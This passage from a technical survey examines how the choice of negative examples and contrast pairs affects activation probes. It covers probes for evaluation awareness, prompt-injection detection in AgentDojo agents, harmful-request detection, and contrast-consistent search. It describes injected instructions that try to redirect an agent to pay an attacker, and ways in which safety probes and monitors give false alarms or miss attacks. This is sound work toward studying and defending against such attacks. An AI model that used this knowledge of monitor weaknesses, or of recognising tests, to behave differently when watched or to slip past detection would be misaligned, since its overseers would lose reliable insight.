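Matched negatives work better with some fitting methods than with others. If they make up half of the negatives, the difference in means is (1, 1.5). A reformatted chat message then scores 4.5, still above the midpoint of about 3.9 between the two class averages. Fitting a classifier to maximize the gap between the classes gives (1, 0) instead, because the reformatted messages, like the dogs in the cat example, are the negatives closest to the positives.

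### Chat messages that look like tests

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) collected all four kinds of prompt. The benchmark questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic). The chat messages were the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a public collection. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The tests in chat style were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a data set for testing how well models reason about conversations.

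The chat messages originally had a median length of 113 characters, against 248 for the benchmark questions. Devbunova therefore selected chat messages with a spread of lengths similar to that of the questions, which left 1,076 prompts in each class. Logistic-regression probes read the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of prompts that the probe at layer 24 labelled as tests.

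| Prompt | Trained on the usual contrast | Trained with layout balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual contrast produced the pattern from the two-feature example, and the other layers gave nearly the same numbers. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than formality. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers in some of the first rewrites. With these answers present, the probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. Removing the answers raised the share to about 95%.

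This is strong evidence that a benchmark layout is enough to trigger the usual probe, but the probe may still be right about what the model represents. The labels record where a prompt came from, which is information the model doesn't have. A chat message rewritten as a question with four lettered options looks like a test to a person too, so a probe that perfectly tracked whether the model represented a prompt as a test might flag many of these rewrites.

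Models may use layout to recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six fairly small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their reasoning. Layout and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than five billion parameters, but about 60% near 12 billion, where models more often recognised a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. Stated reasons don't always match the computation behind an answer. If they do here, "looks like a benchmark" may be most of what a small model represents about being tested, and balancing the layout would remove the feature the model uses.

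### Did the balanced probe learn the concept?

Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept once layout no longer predicted the label. The evidence for this is weaker, because the balanced probe was trained on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested on the other 20%, so both sets came from the same four sources. The probe could have classified prompts by source, since a linear probe can give positive weight to features typical of benchmark questions and MuTual dialogues, and negative weight to features typical of chat messages and DeepSeek-V3's rewrites.

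Length and phrasing could both be such marks. The MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the benchmark questions and the ordinary chat messages, and every reformatted message contains DeepSeek-V3's phrasing. The first line of an everyday dialogue also contains little evidence that the model is being tested, yet the probe labelled 100% of these lines as tests. The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% is not a like-for-like comparison either, because only the balanced probe was trained on reformatted messages.

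Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections for testing whether models refuse. Neither probe labelled any of them as a test. If the balanced probe had learned to recognise prompts that come from tests, it should have labelled some of them as tests. These requests read like messages from a malicious user, so the model may not represent them as tests either. A more informative experiment would hold out entire sources, for example by testing the probe on another benchmark that a different model had rewritten as chat.

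Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test whether models can make the distinction themselves. In 32 runs with open models, the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, no better than guessing, although the balanced probe had used that model's activations to separate the same kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Either the model has information that it doesn't use in its answers, or the probe relied on features of the prompts' sources that are unrelated to being tested.

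Nayan and colleagues favour the first explanation, based on a different experiment. They paraphrased prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains 200 test-like and 200 ordinary prompts. One model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but probes trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98.

That robustness could also come from a confound that survives paraphrasing. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that a classifier using only word counts separates the two halves of the same SAD set with an AUROC of 0.993. The test half consists of artificial multiple-choice questions and the other half of real requests. Words such as "choice" and "say" point to a test, while "write" and "message" point to ordinary use. A paraphrase can change many words without changing whether the text is a question about choices or a request to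 write something.

Researchers still use this set, sometimes with one cue balanced across the classes. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) trains its probe on prompts that ask whether a text comes from testing or deployment. In each class, "Testing" is option A for 100 prompts and option B for the other 100. This prevents the probe from relying on a preference for one letter, but the texts in the two classes still differ in subject and purpose.

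### The same text with a different announcement

Paired prompts keep the task the same and change only what the prompt says about the situation, so the two classes don't differ in subject. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 such pairs. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models they studied, the resulting direction distinguished real chat messages from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

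MASK questions and chat messages differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect these differences, because the training pairs match in all three. But the test sets don't match, so a direction that happens to overlap with a difference in topic or length will still separate them, and may rank them in either order. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the probe tended to rank the benchmark questions as more like real use than the real chats. However, a control with random directions suggests that the separation at the best layers is not just accidental.

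A direction built from a contrast pair also reflects the wording used to present the prompt as a test or as ordinary use. To measure this effect, Noël wrote six wordings for each and put identical task texts into all 36 combinations. In ten models, two directions built with the same wording from different halves of the texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built with different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37.

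Noël attributes about 27% of the variation to something common to all 36 directions, 40% to the wording of the test announcement and 32% to the wording of the ordinary-use announcement. Two directions that share neither wording would therefore have a cosine of only about 0.27. The average is 0.37 because some pairs share one wording. If two researchers each averaged over six wordings on each side, with no wordings in common between them, the expected cosine between their directions would be about 0.7. Varying the wording therefore recovers more of what the announcements have in common, which adding more task texts can't do. The exact figures depend on the wordings Noël chose.

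The choice of wording can reverse a conclusion about whether larger models have more evaluation awareness, a question on which two earlier studies disagreed. Noël tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15.

Noël also tested how well directions score when they carry no information about testing. Noël kept the pairs in a published data set but chose at random which member of each pair to label as the test. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, measured as the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the best layer. They can score this high because the measure takes the best of many layers and counts AUROCs below 0.5 as well as above it. An AUROC that looks well above chance can therefore be typical of a meaningless direction.

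### Clean twins and look-alikes

Researchers can establish whether a text contains a hidden instruction more easily than whether a model takes a prompt to be a test, so they can match positive and negative examples more closely when they build probes for prompt injection. These probes are also used in practice as a low-compute first filter for the e-mails, files and web pages that an AI agent reads.

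Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a model that reads screenshots of web pages. Their probe distinguished pages with a malicious banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the malicious text with gibberish of the same length, in the same font, colour and position. The probe distinguished the malicious banners from the gibberish with an AUROC of 0.489, no better than guessing. It distinguished them from plain coloured rectangles with an AUROC of 0.990, so it was reacting to the presence of text in a banner. It may also have picked up some meaning, since it reached 0.718 against banners with harmless commands. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 test cases.

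Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, extended this approach to six open models working as text-based agents. They used AgentDojo, which simulates four applications: a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel-booking site. An agent might open a bill to pay it and find a request to send money to an attacker's account. In the standard training data, the positives are moments when the agent has just read injected text. The negatives are other moments in the same attacked runs, before the injection arrives or later, when the agent reads something ordinary.

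These positives and negatives also differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only the conversation, such as the number of steps so far and the length of the latest text. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model, nearly matching the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. A classifier using only the four numbers about position reached 0.80 to 0.86.

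To find out what the probes used, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with other versions of the same moment:

- **Clean twin:** the same moment in a run of the same task without the attack.
- **Harmless look-alike:** the attack's formatting around a harmless notice, such as a change to a meeting time.
- **Harmless instruction:** a sentence meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.
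- **Plain-text attack:** the attacker's request without its formatting.

A probe should flag only the last of these. Kale and Vishwanath compared three versions: the standard probe, a different linear classifier trained on the same data, and that second classifier trained with clean runs and look-alikes as matched negatives. The third version's positives also included plain-text attacks, so that formatting alone wouldn't predict an attack. The table gives the median share flagged across the six models at a cut-off of 0.5.

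| Application | Test case | Standard probe | Second classifier, standard data | Second classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Clean twin | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Seen in training | Harmless look-alike | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Seen in training | Harmless instruction | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Seen in training | Plain-text attack | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| New | Clean twin | 70% | 39% | 6% |
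| New | Harmless look-alike | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| New | Harmless instruction | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| New | Plain-text attack | 95% | 89% | 58% |

For applications in the probes' training data, false alarms fell from 80% to 17% on clean twins and from 98% to 11% on look-alikes. Changing the classifier accounts for 21 of the 63 percentage points on twins and 3 of the 87 on look-alikes, and changing the training data accounts for the rest. False alarms also fell on harmless instructions, which were not in any probe's training data.

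The standard probe usually scored a real injection higher than its clean twin, with a median AUROC of 0.87. It still flagged both, because the point in the conversation was enough by itself to push the clean twin's score above the cut-off.

### What each kind of negative removed

Kale and Vishwanath then added the new examples to the standard data one kind at a time. The table shows false alarms in applications seen in training. The first row differs slightly from the earlier table because these probes used a different layer.

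| Added to the standard data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Clean twins removed most of the position cue but had little effect on the formatting cue. Look-alikes removed most of the formatting cue and also reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 37%. False alarms probably fell because a look-alike occurs at the same moment as the attack, so it also serves as a negative example at that position. Look-alikes also match the attack's formatting, whereas clean twins have none of it.

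The second row adds as many clean examples as the twins do, but from other points in the conversation, and this reduces false alarms on twins only to 45%. The benefit of the twins therefore came mostly from matching the point in the conversation, not from having more clean data.

### The cost in new applications

Matching also made the probe miss more attacks in unfamiliar applications, where it flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Look-alikes seem to be the main cause. When Kale and Vishwanath added only twins to the standard data, the share flagged fell from 87% to 76%, and when they added only look-alikes, it fell to 60%.

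Part of the loss comes from the 0.5 cut-off. In new applications, the matched probe ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins better than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. But its scores were lower overall, so fewer attacks passed the cut-off.

Changing the cut-off can change which probe catches more attacks, so it doesn't settle which is better. Kale and Vishwanath looked at attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications. When the cut-off was set to flag 1% of normal texts in the training applications, the matched probe caught 82% of these attacks and the standard probe 80%. When it was set to flag 1% of normal texts in the new application, the matched probe caught 74% and the standard probe 87%. A cut-off that flags so few normal texts lies above most clean twins' scores, so it hides much of the standard probe's weakness.

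A confound can also be useful for detection. If real attacks usually have a recognisable format, a probe that responds to the format will catch them, even though it doesn't measure the attacker's request. But it will also raise false alarms, each of which triggers a slower and more expensive check. Assuming that 1% of texts contain attacks, Kale and Vishwanath estimate that at a cut-off of 0.5, in familiar applications, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million texts for a second check, compared with 74,000 for the matched probe.

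### Harmful requests and their wording

Researchers usually train probes for harmful requests on collections of harmful prompts and collections of ordinary questions and instructions, which differ in phrasing as well as harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained this way reached more than 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same collections. A simple classifier that counts words and short word sequences usually reached more than 95%.

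Wang and colleagues separated harmfulness from phrasing by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests, depending on the model and the training collections. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions of two of the collections without changing their meaning, and the probes' false alarm rate on those fell to between 0% and 17%.

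The probes had therefore learned phrasing that was common in the harmful examples and rare in the ordinary ones. They also reacted to individual words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes capture superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. That is a fair description of these probes, but the experiment doesn't show that the models lack a representation of harmfulness. Phrasing separated the training classes well enough that the probes could fit them without using such a representation. The harmless rewrites are the matched negatives that the original data lacked. Noël's word-count test suggests that the problem is common, because it separated another widely used set of harmful and harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.993, the same as for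 the SAD prompts.

### Cues that nobody matched

A crossed or matched design can show whether a probe relied on a particular cue and how much balancing that cue changes the result, but it can't rule out other cues. For example, the prompt-injection study uses AgentDojo, which reuses the same attacker account within each application. The account details can therefore appear in an attack but not in its clean twin or its look-alike, so a probe could learn to recognise them. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge that this may explain part of the performance in familiar applications. It can't be the whole explanation, because the probe still ranked real attacks above their twins with an AUROC of 0.92 in new applications, which have different accounts.

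The other example concerns formatting. AgentDojo has several attack formats, but all the look-alikes in training used only one. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two of the other formats, the matched probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% for the format it had trained on. The same classifier trained without matched negatives flagged 92%. The benefit of matched negatives partly carried over to the new formats, but the probe had not learned to ignore formatting in general.

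A matched design also doesn't guarantee that the probe uses more than vocabulary. Kale and Vishwanath gave the same matched data to a classifier that counts words and word pairs in the latest text. In familiar applications, this classifier distinguished attacks from their matched clean versions with an AUROC of 0.99, slightly better than the probe's 0.98. It did worse than the probe on plain-text attacks.

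Some cues are hard to anticipate. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They had six models judge real-use transcripts that each of the six had helped to produce. Which model had written the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgments, although it should have explained none. All the judges considered Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Replacing up to nine of the final messages with new ones from the judging model left the effect almost unchanged. The experiment used models' answers to a question rather than probe scores, but a probe could pick up the same cue. In Devbunova's data, for example, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the reformatted chat messages and none of the benchmark questions.

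Leaving out a whole data set can expose reliance on a cue that nobody has identified. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained on 12 of 13 collections of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chats, then tested on the other. They cite earlier work by Fomin in which AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on left-out collections than on those used in training. The data-set-specific features that Fomin examined didn't explain the drop, so the cue responsible remained unknown.

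David and Fomin added an instruction to classify the input before the probe read the activation, which raised AUROC on collections left out of training by up to about four points. In two of the three models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". They don't claim that the probe measures harmfulness itself. Performance on left-out collections couldn't establish that, because a probe can succeed by using a cue that the harmful prompts in every collection share.

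## Contrast pairs without labels: contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false can learn the labellers' mistakes, and this kind of training requires questions whose answers are known. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS completes each question with two opposite answers and looks for a direction along which the two versions get opposite scores. A direction for truth should meet this condition, because one answer is true and the other is false.

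CCS still depends on the choice of a contrast class, even though every question supplies its own negative. The researcher chooses the questions, the two answers and the wording around them, and later experiments show that these choices can determine which feature the probe finds.

### Building the pairs

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researcher turns it into two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation at the end of each, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. The texts differ in two obvious ways: they end in different words, and one is true and the other false. The difference in wording is the same in every pair and usually much larger, so Burns and colleagues remove it before training. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions, μ⁺, from each "Yes" version, and the average of all the "No" versions, μ⁻, from each "No" version:

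*x̃*⁺ = *x*⁺ − μ⁺ and *x̃*⁻ = *x*⁻ − μ⁻

Suppose a model has three features, "says yes", "true" and "animal", and the data set contains only the cat question and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", whose answer is no.

| Text | Before normalising | After normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 1.5) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (0, −1, 3) | (0, −1, 1.5) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, −1, 0) | (0, −1, −1.5) |
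| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1.5) |

Subtracting the "No" version from the "Yes" version now gives (0, 2, 0) for the question about cats and (0, −2, 0) for the question about the sum. "Animal" cancels within each pair, and normalising has removed "says yes". "True" remains only because the correct answer is "Yes" to one question and "No" to the other. If both answers were "Yes", normalising would have removed "true" as well.

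### The two losses

The probe turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true, *p*(*x*) = σ(θ · *x̃* + *b*), where θ is the direction and *b* a constant. Training adjusts both to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence loss penalises a pair unless one of its probabilities is close to 0. The table shows what four possible probes do with the cat question, with *b* set to 0.

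| Direction θ | *p* for "Yes" | *p* for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: (0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Animal: (0, 0, 2) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| True: (0, 2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.01 |
| False: (0, −2, 0) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.01 |

To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", ½[*p*(*x*⁺) + 1 − *p*(*x*⁻)]. For the "true" direction this average is 0.88, so the probe answers "Yes". Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when θ · (*x̃*⁺ − *x̃*⁻) is positive, so only the difference within the pair affects the answer.

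The "true" and "false" directions have the same loss, so training can't determine whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues describe a way to settle this without labels, but in their evaluations they used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy on the test answers. As in Noël's test, this raises the accuracy of even meaningless directions above chance. In Fry and colleagues' experiments, random directions averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 71% for CCS and 87% for probes trained with labels.

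### How much the pairs contribute

Burns and colleagues first tested CCS in 2022 on six language models and ten data sets, with subjects ranging from film reviews to common sense. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%. These averages exclude the model T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten data sets.

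Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the probe could detect something the model's answers didn't reflect. But starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because it was misleading.

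The same paper also tests a simpler method that uses neither loss and instead classifies each question by the top component from principal component analysis (PCA) of the normalised within-pair differences. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, 1.1 points below CCS. In 2023, Scott Emmons argued from this comparison that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and that the losses add little. He used an earlier version of the table, which gave 69.2% for the PCA method.

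The variance that PCA maximises explains why the two methods perform so similarly. Let *X* be the score of a "Yes" version along some direction and *Y* the score of the matching "No" version. Normalising makes both averages zero, so

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*]

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two versions have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. In the example, "true" has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and "animal" has 2.25 + 2.25 − 4.5 = 0. PCA therefore rewards both properties without mentioning either.

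Methods with similar accuracy can find different directions. Fry and colleagues compared several losses on the same pairs and found that PCA was slightly more accurate than CCS on average, at 73% against 71%, but the PCA and CCS directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.17. Two CCS probes trained from different random starting points also differed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78. Fry and colleagues concluded that CCS succeeds because of the paired data and not because of one particular loss.

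### Any yes/no feature fits the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the two losses. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that every yes/no feature of the questions can satisfy both losses perfectly.

Let *h* be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if the question contains the letter "z". Now take a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. Then

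consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0, because *h* is either 0 or 1

prediction = ½[*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*)] = *h*

Both losses are as low as possible, and the probe answers "Yes" to exactly those questions that contain a "z".

A second theorem extends this to probes that aren't perfectly confident. Replacing both of a CCS probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value, for any chosen set of questions, flips the probe's answers to those questions. The consistency loss stays the same, because *p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) − 1 only changes sign before it is squared. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original formula. So for any set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

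The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. CCS trains a linear probe, which can respond only to features that the model represents along some direction. A "z" in the question appears in both versions of the pair, so a direction for "contains a z" would give both the same score and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe needs a feature that combines the "z" with the answer, and most models probably have no prominent feature of that kind. The proof undermines the argument that a low loss is evidence that a probe measures truth, but it takes experiments to show which features CCS finds.

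### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments in 2023, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They used film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the two answers. They added the word "Banana" to the end of both prompts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both prompts in the other half.

On the ordinary prompts, PCA, CCS and k-means clustering all recovered the sentiment of the reviews well. With the random words added, they classified sentiment no better than chance. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed". The results for CCS depended on the random starting point, and many of the 50 runs separated the two words perfectly. Logistic regression with labels still classified sentiment well, so the information was still there. The effect was weaker on some other data sets and in a model trained to follow instructions.

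A more realistic experiment added the opinion of Alice, a character the prompt introduced as an expert. Half the prompts said Alice thought the review was positive and half said negative, regardless of its actual sentiment. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In the instruction-trained model, this effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

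In another version, the task was to identify a text's topic, and Alice gave no opinion on the text in question. Worked examples in the prompt showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given for companies and the right answer for other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

A word that appears in both versions of a pair should cancel out, so it is surprising that "Banana" has any effect. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how this can happen. Suppose the model has an exclusive-or feature, which is 1 when a text ends with exactly one of "positive" and "Banana", and 0 otherwise.

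| Added word | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Shed | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The feature changes within every pair, so it is consistent in the sense CCS requires. Its average difference is zero, so normalising doesn't remove it. If it is more prominent than sentiment, PCA will select it. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent such combinations.

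Alice's opinion may work in the same way. When Alice thinks a review is positive, the "positive" version repeats her word and the "negative" version doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues therefore caution that the probe may detect whether two words match rather than what Alice believes. Either way, the two versions of a pair differ in more than truth, because one also agrees with Alice.

### Normalising within clusters

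Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix based on this explanation. They first average the two activations in each pair. In the earlier example, "true" is 1 in one version and −1 in the other, so it averages to 0, while anything the versions share, such as "Banana", remains. They then cluster the pairs by these averages and normalise the two sides separately within each cluster, rather than over the whole data set.

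In a cluster that contains only "Banana" prompts, the exclusive-or feature has the same difference, −1, in every pair, so subtracting the averages removes it. The sentiment feature remains as long as the cluster contains both positive and negative reviews. The table shows the accuracy for sentiment in Mistral-7B.

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalising | Normalising within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
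| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

The repair recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. Logistic regression with labels was still more accurate, at 94% with random words and 85% with Alice. Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractors had less effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they could not reproduce the effect of the anti-capitalist Alice in any of the three models they tried.

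Clustering doesn't help when the wording of the whole prompt changes. Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free probes became more accurate when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful, literal-minded professor. Laurito and colleagues repeated this with true and false claims. The accuracy of PCA rose from 66% with a plain prompt to 79% with the professor prompt, and that of CCS rose from 66% to 76%. Normalising within clusters left these figures almost unchanged, because every pair in a data set had the same instructions.

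Logistic regression with labels scored 81% with either prompt, so a linear probe could also recover the answers with the plain prompt. The professor prompt probably made truth a more prominent difference between the two versions, which matters only to a method that has to find the direction without labels.

The benefit of clustering may also depend on the task. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried it on solutions to mathematical word problems, with prompts that mentioned a professor's answer. Clustering did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA.

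### The mix of questions

CCS uses no labels, but it still depends on how many of the questions have the answer "Yes". Suppose a true text has an amount *t* of the "true" feature and a false text has −*t*, and let *r* be the fraction of questions whose correct answer is "Yes". The "Yes" versions then have an average of (2*r* − 1)*t*, and the "No" versions have the opposite. Normalising subtracts both averages, so the difference within a pair becomes

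- 4(1 − *r*)*t* for questions whose answer is "Yes"
- −4*rt* for questions whose answer is "No"

The variance of these differences is 16*r*(1 − *r*)*t*². This is 4*t*² when the answers are evenly split, 1.44*t*² when 90% are "Yes", 0.16*t*² when 99% are, and zero when all are. If a distractor had a variance of 2*t*², the first principal component would follow truth in a balanced data set, but it would follow the distractor once more than about 85% of the answers were "Yes".

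An uneven mix of answers can also cause errors even when the probe has the right direction. With 90% "Yes" answers, normalising subtracts 1.6*t* from every difference. A typical "Yes" question starts at 2*t* and ends at 0.4*t*, still on the correct side of zero. A "Yes" question on which the model is less confident might start at 1.2*t* and end at −0.4*t*, so the probe would classify it as "No".

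CCS has a contrast class, although nobody labels it. It compares questions whose answer is "Yes" with questions whose answer is "No", and the direction it finds can reflect any difference between the two groups. If one group is missing, the method has nothing to compare. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing every data set, which requires knowing the answers.

Canavan and colleagues measured the effect in Llama 3.1 8B by varying the share of correct solutions in a set of mathematical word problems. The model judged whether each proposed solution was correct. When all the training solutions were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with a balanced set, as the algebra predicts. When all the solutions were incorrect, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better.

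The algebra is the same for both cases, so it must leave something out. It assumes that the model represents every false solution as equally false. But incorrect solutions may vary more in how obviously wrong they are than correct ones do in how obviously right they are. Some variation along the truth direction would then remain after normalising. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising but don't test this explanation.

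Uneven sets are likely in the applications where researchers want label-free methods. In a search for malicious computer commands, for example, nearly all the available commands will be harmless. Canavan and colleagues trained on sets in which 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. No method trained on these sets exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at separating safe sequences from malicious ones. A probe trained with labels on an unrelated task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 in the smaller version.

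As a possible remedy, Canavan and colleagues suggest guessing the labels with a weak classifier and using the guesses to balance the set. They didn't test this, and they note that a prominent distractor could mislead the weak classifier too.

### Relative contrast consistency

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) changed what the search optimises. They first trained probes on each loss separately, using Llama-2-7B and five data sets on which CCS worked well. Average accuracies ranged from 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss. Contrary to the original motivation for CCS, the confidence loss seemed to account for most of its accuracy.

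The consistency loss can be tiny even for a direction that carries no information. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, every score is close to zero, so every probability is close to 0.5 and the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1. Schouten and Bloem confirmed that the consistency loss alone leads to such directions. The confidence loss counteracts this by favouring directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not that variation is related to the contrast.

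They concluded that the search should look for *relative* contrast consistency. The sum of the two scores in a pair should be small compared with how much the scores vary along that direction. One version of this idea keeps only the last term of the variance formula and finds the direction that maximises

−2E[*XY*]

The solution is an eigenvector of a matrix calculated from the pairs, so a computer can find it directly, without a random starting point. Its eigenvalue measures how strongly the two versions vary in opposite ways along that direction.

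Suppose that in one direction the scores of the two versions vary independently, each with a variance of 9. In the truth direction, the scores are exact opposites, each with a variance of 4. PCA gives the first direction 9 + 9 = 18 and the truth direction 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, so it wrongly picks the first. The new criterion gives them 0 and 8, so it picks the truth direction.

Schouten and Bloem found real cases that resemble this example. They read the activations either at the answer word or at the full stop after it. At the answer word, PCA matched CCS on most data sets. The table shows accuracies at the full stop, where the CCS figures are medians of 30 runs.

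| Data set | CCS | PCA | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Locations of cities | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |
| Film reviews | 88% | 87% | 89% |

These results limit Emmons's argument. In the first three data sets, the pairs contained the information, since a lower-ranked principal component was 92% to 97% accurate. But the component with the most variance was about something else, so the criterion for choosing a direction mattered a lot.

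### Checking what the pairs isolate

The eigenvalues can also be used to check the pairs. If the two versions differ in only one feature, the largest eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for the Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread in the data sets where CCS gave unreliable results.

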